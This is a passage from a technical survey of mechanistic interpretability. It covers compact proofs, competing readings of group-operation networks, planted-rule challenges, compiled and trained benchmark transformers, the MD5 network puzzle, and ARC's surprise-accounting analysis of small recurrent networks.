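| Bound parts of the network separately, after regrouping | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The method with at most three different numbers keeps the largest and last numbers fixed and fills the other places with copies of a single smaller number. Because attention blends its inputs, if the network is right for each smaller number on its own, it is also right for any mixture of them. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million, while the proven accuracy falls by less than five percentage points.

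Bounding the parts separately avoids even these combinations of three numbers, but it has to assume the worst for each part. Suppose one part of the network adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the last number is small and 10 when it is large, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0. Regrouping reduces this gap. If a part depends mainly on one number, the program can move most of its contribution into another part that depends on the same number before it looks for the worst case. The researchers know from reading the weights which parts depend on which numbers, and using this knowledge doubled the proven accuracy.

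Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its most harmful value, so small errors can greatly weaken the bound. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and keeping only the main pattern of that product introduces little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would be quicker, but the proof would then have to assume that all the small errors combine in the worst way. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy bound useless. For example, 10,000 errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 10.

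Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in real networks. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, the idea behind ARC's mechanistic estimates.

A bound can also help grade a reading. Among the 151 networks, those with a more dominant attention pattern tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any such explanation for accuracy and simplicity. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing fundamentally new about these networks from the proofs.

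### Three readings of networks that combine shuffles

Compact proofs have been more informative where researchers disagreed about what a network does. The main example concerns networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations, such as the shuffles of a row of cards. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. Five cards have 120 shuffles. The order of two shuffles can matter even with three cards. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, but making the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Clock arithmetic is also a group, whose operations are turns of the hand by whole hours.

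The networks receive two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as the two combined. Each shuffle is a separate symbol, and the networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group gives each element a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations made of sines and cosines. For the five-card shuffles, one choice is a 5×5 matrix with 1s marking where each card goes and 0s elsewhere. This representation contains a smaller 4×4 one called the standard representation. The sign representation gives each shuffle a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise.

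In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. With the 5×5 tables, this sum counts the cards that end up where they started, so it reaches its maximum of 5 only when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the same steps give 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the logit in the rotation reading.

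The main network had 128 hidden units and used only the sign and standard representations. These accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest of the variation did not increase the loss. Removing the standard matrix of the combined shuffle from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern with seven groups and also in transformers, although networks trained from different seeds often used different representations.

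A version of the margin theorem for groups supports part of this account. In the squaring networks that Morwani and colleagues consider, each hidden unit belongs to a single representation when the margin is as large as possible. For the five-card shuffles, the theorem also implies that every representation except the trivial one appears, whereas the ReLU networks most often used two.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and came to a different conclusion. In their reading, most hidden units keep track of where a card goes. Suppose a unit tracks whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. The shuffle that happens first moves this card from place 5 to some place i, and the next one moves a card from some place j to place 1. The combined shuffle makes the move only if i = j. The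 unit can therefore use input weights like these:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if this is i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight if this is j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when i = j. A second unit with the signs reversed is needed for negative totals, as in the 1986 symmetry network. An active unit therefore rules out one move, and enough exclusions identify the shuffle. The 24 shuffles that share a value of i form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the full one. Here the smaller group is the set of shuffles that leave the card in place 5 alone. Almost every unit had weights nearly constant on cosets of some smaller group, and Stander and colleagues' ablations were consistent with their account.

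In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card shuffles and found that both descriptions were true of the weights in every network. But neither description fully explained the networks. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset reading did not determine the weights closely enough, because many choices of weights give a total of zero when i = j, and some of those also give totals near zero when i and j differ.

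Wu and colleagues connect the two. The 4×4 matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced directions in four-dimensional space, one for each place in the row. The network projects these directions onto a line, which gives five numbers that correspond to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It has at least one hidden unit for each of the 25 possible moves, and all the units use the same five numbers. Apart from scale, a unit's output weight is −0.8 for answers that include its move and +0.2 for all others.

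The right answer therefore scores highest. The units that track its moves all have totals of zero, so it never receives a −0.8 penalty. A wrong answer also makes five moves, and the totals of the units that track them add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, these totals cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer receives a penalty.

This reading also explained why the networks in the earlier work learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other one needs at least ten directions instead of five, and therefore 100 hidden units instead of 25.

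Wu and colleagues then turned the readings into compact proofs. Under their own reading, an ideal network gives the right answer the same lead for every pair of shuffles, so one run is enough to check it. The program then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal ones, and counts a pair as correct if that distance is smaller than the lead.

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
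|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset reading | 0% | not given |
| Unified reading | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average bound for the unified reading combines values near 100% for about half the networks with 0% for the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their reading. In some, the five numbers differed from unit to unit, and in others, units for some of the moves were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. Inspecting the failed proofs therefore uncovered differences between networks that were absent from the earlier descriptions.

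Wu and colleagues repeated the ablations of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset reading could not be correct, and got results in the same direction. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence for a reading.

A bound of 0% does not refute the coset reading either, because Wu and colleagues wrote the proof program for it themselves and acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too severe. Their own reading also implies that the weights are constant on cosets, so what Stander and colleagues observed about individual units still holds. For the networks with missing units, Wu and colleagues suspect that the remaining units approximate the full sum, as a few sample points can approximate an integral. Other researchers had already used that idea to bound the errors of networks for modular addition.

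## Networks with a known answer, and networks with several

Ablations had seemed to support the coset reading of the shuffle networks, until Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the reading could not describe. It is hard to tell whether a convincing reading is correct when nobody knows for certain what the network does. One way around this is for someone to hide a rule or procedure in a network and have other people try to find it.

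Planting an answer in a network also stops researchers from picking tasks that suit their methods. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Stephen Casper complains that much of the field's progress came from hand-picked models and tasks. In February 2023 he therefore trained two networks on labels from secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules and explain the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, spending about 24 working hours on each before the final tests and write-up.

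### Two secret labelling rules

The first network was a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Casper had picked one image of a 1 and measured every other image's distance from it by adding up the differences between matching pixels. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got the label 0.

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) plotted the activations of the last hidden layer's 200 units along their two main directions of variation. The images formed a V, with label 0 at the corner and label 1 along both arms. They then generated the input that most excites each unit. Many of these inputs looked like the digit 1 or its photographic negative. By their count, 48 units detect the digit, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. The network outputs label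 1 if either group of detectors is active enough, and label 0 otherwise.

They also wrote down a labelling rule. It multiplies each pixel by the matching pixel of Casper's image minus ½, adds up the products, and gives the label 0 if the total falls in a middle range. This looks different from Casper's rule but is almost equivalent. If c is a pixel of his image, either 0 or 1, and x is the matching pixel of another image, then

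|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½).

The distance, summed over all pixels, is a constant minus twice the total in the recovered rule. The match is inexact only because real MNIST images contain some grey pixels. The recovered rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and the network agreed with Casper's rule on 95.6% of test images.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account of the units by removing detectors. Setting the detectors to zero failed because the units that detect the negative do not rest at zero, so they set each unit to its lowest recorded value instead. For images that resembled the negative, removing its detectors this way reduced performance to chance, while removing the detectors for the 1 hardly mattered. For images that resembled the 1, the reverse was true. They also used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the account being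 tested treats as equivalent. Scrubbing all 200 units at once left 93% to 94% of the network's answers unchanged.

Casper called this a clear success, but he regretted publishing the image as a hint. One person used the hint to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. The tests on the detectors are therefore better evidence of a successful reading than the recovery of the rule is.

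The second network was a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, using this rule:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
4. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
5. If the score is now below −3 and x + y < 133, add 5.5.
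6. The label is 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 30 and y = 40, the score is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the label is 1. For x = 30 and y = 10, step 2 adds nothing, so the score is −3 and the label is 0.

In a second post with the same title, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found nothing like these steps. They held the attention proportions at their averages, which left 92.9% of the answers unchanged. With attention fixed, the vector that reaches the MLP is a contribution from x plus one from y, and only two directions in it matter much. Along each direction, the network in effect looks up a number for x and one for y and adds them. The MLP outputs 1 if both totals are above their thresholds. This description matched the network with fixed attention on 97.9% of pairs and the original network on 91.5%. Under causal scrubbing, the original network kept about 94% of its performance.

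On this account, the network had compressed the training labels into four lists of numbers and filled in the missing pairs from their neighbours. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the rule could not be read from the weights because the network had never learned it. They did not consider this a failure, since their aim was to understand the network. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He was more pessimistic, arguing that if networks usually interpolate between examples, researchers should not expect to find many procedures as neat as the rotations in modular addition.

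Casper also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between labels, although it had learned the irregular stripes that step 4 produces. One possible reason is that step 4 depends only on x, so the network can store its effect as a separate number for each x, whereas the curves depend on both inputs.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023) disputes the solution for the same transformer and describes a procedure that works row by row, where a row holds all the pairs with the same x. Some hidden units push the right-hand part of a row towards 1, others push the whole row towards 1, and others push the left or right part towards 0. Four of the 1,024 units were enough to match the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also seemed to matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. Holding all eight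 heads at their averages preserved 92.9% of the answers, and leaving two of them free raised this to 98.9%.

The two accounts may be partly compatible, because if a number for x plus a number for y has to pass a threshold, the number for x helps determine where in x's row the answer changes. But if the row-by-row account is right and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong reading passed causal scrubbing, as the post points out. The post's own check was a hand-built transformer that follows Casper's rule exactly, but the post concedes that this is also imperfect evidence, since the trained network may work differently.

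Casper and colleagues later planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer, in a larger image classifier. In their earlier tests, the best method helped people pick the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries in the contest, which ended in March 2024, and one set a new record.

### Compiling a program into weights

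Casper's rules specified what the networks should answer but not how they should work it out. We can be certain of the procedure inside a network only if someone put it there. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this by translating a program into the weights of a transformer, with no training.

The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each item separately becomes an MLP, and one that combines items from different positions becomes an attention head. One of Lindner and colleagues' programs reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it works in two steps:

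| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter "x"? (MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far (attention) | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

Another program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then uses attention to move the number there. For 30, 10, 20, the counts are 3, 1 and 2.

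The compiler first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or attention head for each operation from a library of ready-made parts, assigns these to layers and fills in the weight tables. Each variable gets its own positions in the vector that passes through the network. The program for counting "x" uses a vector of 14 values. Twelve of them hold the input and some fixed information, one records whether the letter is "x", and one holds the average.

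When an interpretability method fails on a compiled network, the failure is clear because the right answer is known. Success is less informative because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units and each unit takes part in several features. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method.

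One attempt to make the networks more realistic was to squeeze the vector into fewer values. The compiled weights were frozen, and one extra table was trained to translate between the long vector and a shorter one. The program for counting "x" worked about as well with 6 values as with 14. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate too, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original has a separate place in the vector for each possible position in the sorted list, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this small amount of training had changed the procedure, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

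### Training a network to hold a known circuit

To answer the objection about tidy weights, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* from scratch while forcing them to follow a known procedure. Of the 86 small transformers in the collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for part of a language model.

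Gupta and colleagues train their networks by swapping values between inputs. Suppose one attention head should compute a particular intermediate value in a program. The method runs the program on one input but replaces this value with the one from a second input, and makes the same replacement for the head's activation in the network. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the program's. An earlier version of the method made only these swaps, so parts of the network with no assigned role could still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of those parts, and penalise the network if its answer changes. They trained their 16 main networks until each one passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

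The resulting weights look more natural than compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues show the distribution of weights for one task, where it is close to that of an ordinarily trained network, while most of the compiled weights are zero. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method that searches for circuits by testing which connections affect the output, on their own, ordinary and compiled networks for 11 tasks. When they removed the parts that ACDC had rejected, the accuracy of their networks followed that of ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of compiled networks did.

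Testing on networks with known circuits made it possible to rank methods that earlier comparisons had not separated. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of a network it can switch off. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

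This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. The networks had unusually small gradients, probably because training had pushed their scores on the swap tests to 100%, and small gradients put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the known circuits also affected the answers. They note that zeroing is widely regarded as unreliable, but also that the result may mean the known circuits are not entirely correct. Each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so a method that does well on this collection could still fail on a language model.

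### A hand-built network with about 2,500 linear layers

The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes text and outputs 0 for almost every input. A university student named Alex saw at once that nobody had trained it, because all the weights were whole numbers.

The end of the network was easy to read. The second-to-last layer holds three copies of the same 16 numbers and compares each with a fixed target. If d is the difference between a number and its target, the last layer computes

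ReLU(d − 1) − 2ReLU(d) + ReLU(d + 1).

This is the tent function from the first section, which for whole numbers is 1 when d = 0 and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if all 16 numbers match. The rest of the network therefore had to compute 16 numbers from the text, and the puzzle was to find a text that produced the target numbers.

Alex spent hours tracing connections through the roughly 2,500 linear layers but found no parts that made sense. Next, Alex turned the network into a system of equations and gave it to a solver, which never finished. Many units only copied a value from one layer to the next. Merging these and other redundant units reduced the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Another kind of solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and then made no further progress.

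Alex guessed that a puzzle this hard to solve might well contain a hash function, which turns a text into a short code and is designed to be hard to reverse. The network's layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and Alex confirmed with ChatGPT that common hash functions use repeated blocks. Alex then ran texts through the network and several hash functions, and found that the output of one, MD5, matched the values in the network's second-to-last layer. The target code was already visible in that layer's biases, and a search through pairs of English words eventually found the answer.

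Once Alex knew what to look for, much of the network became readable. Alex matched its units to the variables of MD5 and found an error that the designers had not known about. The network gave the wrong code for texts of more than 32 characters. MD5 splits the length of the text, measured in bits, into numbers below 256, so the network should have stored 384 as 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256), but it stored 384 and 0. The designers' description of the network as computing MD5 was therefore slightly wrong, since it holds only for short texts. A few matching outputs had been enough to identify the function, but finding the error took a detailed reading of the network.

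### Recovering the weights from behaviour

Knowing what a network computes is sometimes enough to work out its weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove that someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs can often recover a ReLU network's weights, up to reordering and rescaling its hidden units.

One method recovers a ReLU network's weights from the kinks in its output, where a unit switches on or off and the output's rate of change jumps. Between kinks, the rate is constant. In the textbook XOR network, the kinks lie along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. These equations give the incoming weights and biases of the two hidden units, apart from scale. The rate changes by +1 at the first line and −2 at the second, which gives the outgoing weights.

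In a deeper network, the kinks of first-layer units still lie along straight lines (or flat surfaces, if there are more than two inputs). The kinks of later units bend wherever they cross the kinks of an earlier unit, because the earlier unit switches on or off there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. The algorithm can therefore recover the first layer from the kinks that never bend and then work through the later layers in order.

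Rolnick and Körding tested this on small networks, both trained and untrained. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, very accurately. But the theorem has exceptions. If one unit is always off when another is on, the weight between them may never affect the output, in which case no experiment can reveal it. The tent function is another exception, because its two mirror-image networks have kinks in the same places and the output doesn't show on which side of its kink each unit is active. The method also requires exact outputs for any input the experimenter chooses, and it fails if a little noise is added to them.

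### One network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards for explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to list the candidate explanations and test them one by one. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses and where they are.

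They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then tried to label every unit with a logic gate by dividing the unit's activations into a low range that stands for 0 and a high range that stands for 1. A set of labels passed if each unit's value followed correctly from the values of the units that feed it. In total, 45,543 sets of labels passed, an average of about 536 per circuit.

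The textbook XOR network shows how this can happen. Its first hidden unit has the values 0, 1, 1, 2 on the four inputs. The unit is an OR gate if the dividing line is at 0.5 and an AND gate if it is at 1.5. The AND label fails because the output unit would then receive the same values for (0,0) and (0,1), which need different outputs. With the OR label, the output gate could still be either "first but not second" or XOR, since these differ only when the first hidden unit is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens.

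The OR label passes even though the unit counts, because the test only separates high values from low ones, which puts 1 and 2 in the same group. The ablation from the first section doesn't reveal the mistake either if the output is also split at 0.5, because 0, 1, 1, 2 then becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, as the OR label predicts.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for its intermediate values in the network. They used the same kind of swap test as InterpBench. A match passed only if swapping a value in the formula and the corresponding activations in the network always gave the same answer. Both formulas they tried passed, with a total of 159 perfect matches in different places in the network.

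As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with formulas. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit approach, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the formula approach. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

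These totals exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same formula in different units, or differ only in what a gate would do in a case that never arises. But some of the conflicts are real, since different formulas passed the swap test in the same network.

Méloux and colleagues' result does not contradict Rolnick and Körding's. Rolnick and Körding's method recovers a network's weights from its exact output on any input, including numbers such as 0.3 or −7. Méloux and colleagues already had the weights and looked for a simpler description, made only of logic gates, which they judged on inputs at or near 0 and 1. Many such descriptions fit because each leaves out most of what the network does. Far fewer would fit if they had to describe the ReLU arithmetic exactly, but for a large network such a description would be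 no easier to understand than the weights.

### Brackets without a visible stack

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of a single network. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much networks that do the same task can differ, and whether someone can tell what a whole network is doing by looking at one part of it. Their task uses several types of bracket, which have to close in the right order. For example, `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. After `[()`, the only closing bracket allowed next is `]`.

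The usual program for matching brackets keeps a stack, a list of open brackets, and removes the latest one when it closes. A transformer could do something similar by attending to the last bracket that is still open, and earlier researchers had seen attention patterns of this kind. Wen and colleagues prove that many other patterns work equally well. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer has already worked out each bracket's type and depth. Apart from some technical conditions, the second layer's attention only has to make the contributions of a matched pair cancel.

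A matched pair of brackets makes no difference to which bracket must close next. If each pair left even a small trace in the network, a long string could contain thousands of them, and their combined trace would outweigh that of the one bracket that matters. A network that is right for strings of every length must therefore keep no trace of matched pairs.

Even attention that treats all positions equally can meet the requirement. Each opening bracket can contribute a vector for its type and depth, and the bracket that closes it can contribute the same vector with the opposite sign. For [(), the two round brackets cancel and only the vector for [ is left. An MLP can then read off the answer. The attention pattern is flat and contains no sign of the task, because the values that attention passes on and the MLP perform the whole computation. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with attention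 fixed in this way, and the models were more than 99% accurate.

Ordinary training also produced a variety of patterns. Networks with two layers and one attention head were all at least 97% accurate, but most did not show the stack-like pattern, and their patterns changed with the random start. On one test string, the average difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received information about position, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The variation fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer in one particular form, so a network's design can considerably narrow the range of patterns that training produces.

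Wen and colleagues also prove that looking at a single table of weights can mislead. Given a large enough transformer with random weights, one can almost always delete weights in two ways to produce two networks that match in one chosen table but compute different functions. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, and networks from ordinary training may be easier to distinguish by a single table.

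None of this rules out reading a network as a whole, and Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict research on complete circuits. The best readings of modular addition and of the 1986 symmetry network already follow the computation from input to output. The balance requirement also describes how several weight tables work together. The more a trained network violated it, the worse the network tended to do on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. Adding a penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy on such strings.

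### Stricter tests, or several answers

One response to these results is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation which correctly predicts a network's behaviour, or lets people control it, may be good enough even if others do the same. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Some competing explanations of networks are also compatible. Wu and colleagues found that the matrix and coset descriptions were both true of the shuffle networks.

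This reply works less well when people want to know how a network will behave on new inputs. The counting and difference procedures for XOR, for example, give different outputs for (½, ½). People who want to predict the output for such inputs need to know which procedure the network uses, and testing it on those inputs is often the quickest way to find out.

Others would make the tests stricter. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they see little reason to reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than its rival. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. InterpBench comes close to this by training its networks so that the unused parts have no effect. Ordinary networks aren't trained this way, so a reader would have to check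 each part the explanation omits.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a proposal to judge an explanation by several independent tests instead of one. These could include a compact proof and a control that runs the method on a network trained on shuffled labels, where there is no rule to find. ARC goes further and treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss. Two explanations can then both be valid, but the one with the more accurate estimate for the same amount of computation is better.

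## How soon full understanding fails as networks grow

If an explanation has to yield an estimate of how often a network is right, the largest network anyone can currently explain in one family of recurrent networks has somewhere between 32 and 432 weights.

The family is part of AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that ARC released in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights, and ARC trained them on four kinds of simple task. At the time, researchers were debating whether to aim for complete explanations or settle for useful partial ones. ARC complained that researchers had put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with the work they had put into partly understanding enormous ones.

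Each network in this family reads a list of numbers, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and gives the position of the second-largest. ARC has studied three of them closely:

| Weights | Hidden units | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
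| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

### Two ways to grade an explanation

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. Estimating a network's accuracy at 10%, knowing only that it chooses among ten positions, would count. But the estimate can't rest on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0. If it outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs, someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its total for those hundred inputs, but must keep assuming 0 for the rest until it finds a reason in the weights to change that.

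ARC's more practical measure compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs almost instantly. That many runs typically give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC wants to beat sampling because sampling is impractical for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see the disaster happen. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

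The other measure, surprise accounting, is stricter. ARC set it out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It measures coincidences in bits, so a result that had one chance in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. The total for an explanation includes the bits for every check that came out in an unlikely way, plus the bits for whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. ARC calls the understanding full if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. If training picks out one candidate in 2⁴⁰, for instance, the total for a full explanation should be at most 40 bits.

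### Ten weights

After rescaling, the smallest of the three networks updates its two hidden units like this when it reads a number x:

new h₁ = ReLU(−p·h₁ + q·h₂ + x)
new h₂ = ReLU(r·h₁ − s·h₂ − x)

The weights p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. At the end, h₁ raises the logit for the first position and lowers the logit for the second, and h₂ does the opposite.

ARC also built a version by hand in which p, q, r, s and the sizes of the output weights are all exactly 1. It works like this on two inputs:

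| Input | State after first number | State after second number | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | First position |
| (5, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | Second position |

Both answers correctly point to the 3. For any two numbers x₁ and x₂, the final state consists of ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same pair of units as in the XOR networks that take a difference. Only the unit that matches the right answer is on, so this version never makes a mistake.

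In the trained network the weights are not exactly 1, so sometimes both units are on at once. Take a positive x₁, which leaves the state at (x₁, 0). After the second number, h₁ is on if x₂ is greater than p·x₁, and h₂ is on if x₂ is less than r·x₁. There are then three cases:

- If x₂ is greater than r·x₁, only h₁ is on. The network answers "first", which is right because x₂ is the larger number.
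- If x₂ is less than p·x₁, only h₂ is on. The network answers "second", which is also right.
- If x₂ lies between p·x₁ and r·x₁, both are on and pull in opposite directions.

A negative x₁ gives three similar cases. Because the network has no biases, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin on a graph of x₂ against x₁. Within each wedge, the difference between the two logits is a linear function, a₀x₁ − a₁x₂, with both coefficients positive.

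All the mistakes must therefore fall in the two wedges around the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where both units are on. There the network switches its answer along the line a₀x₁ = a₁x₂, which coincides with the diagonal only if the coefficients are equal. In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the line away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. ARC needed only a handful of operations to calculate the prediction, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

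ARC's tally of the surprise in this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| The coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in both middle wedges | 22 |

After this, almost nothing about the accuracy remains surprising, so the remaining surprise adds close to zero bits. Four of the 40 bits seem unnecessary, because the ratio of the coefficients in each outer wedge is simply p, q, r or s, and the count already includes whether each of those is above or below 1. Using 36 bits would not change the conclusion, though, because nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation the training supplied. ARC says only that 40 is a plausible match, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges nearly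 equal. The count also depends on prior expectations, because specifying a sign takes one bit only if plus and minus were equally likely.

### Thirty-two weights

Checking every region worked when there were only six wedges. With four hidden units and three numbers, there are many more regions, and ARC did not consider a list of checks on all of them an adequate explanation. It used approximate symmetries to shorten the list.

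The ten-weight network illustrates how a symmetry helps. If p equalled s, q equalled r and the output weights matched too, the two hidden units would be exact mirror images. Changing the sign of both inputs would then swap the units' values, and every wedge would have a matching wedge on the opposite side of the origin, so three checks would be enough instead of six. In a trained network such equalities hold only roughly, so using one in an estimate reduces computation and surprise but can add some error.

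ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network. They rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation, and they roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network in the sense of surprise accounting, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

### 432 weights

With sixteen hidden units and ten numbers, checking regions is hopeless even with the help of symmetries. ARC instead looked for units whose values mean something, and began with two, numbered 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling and rounding, they follow these rules:

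new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)
new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

Let m be the sum h₂ + h₄, which starts at 0. When the network reads a number x, h₂ becomes m and h₄ becomes the amount by which x exceeds m, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is the larger of m and x, so the sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds any increase from the latest number.

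Three more units depend almost entirely on these two and on each other:

new h₇ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)
new h₆ = ReLU(h₂ − x)
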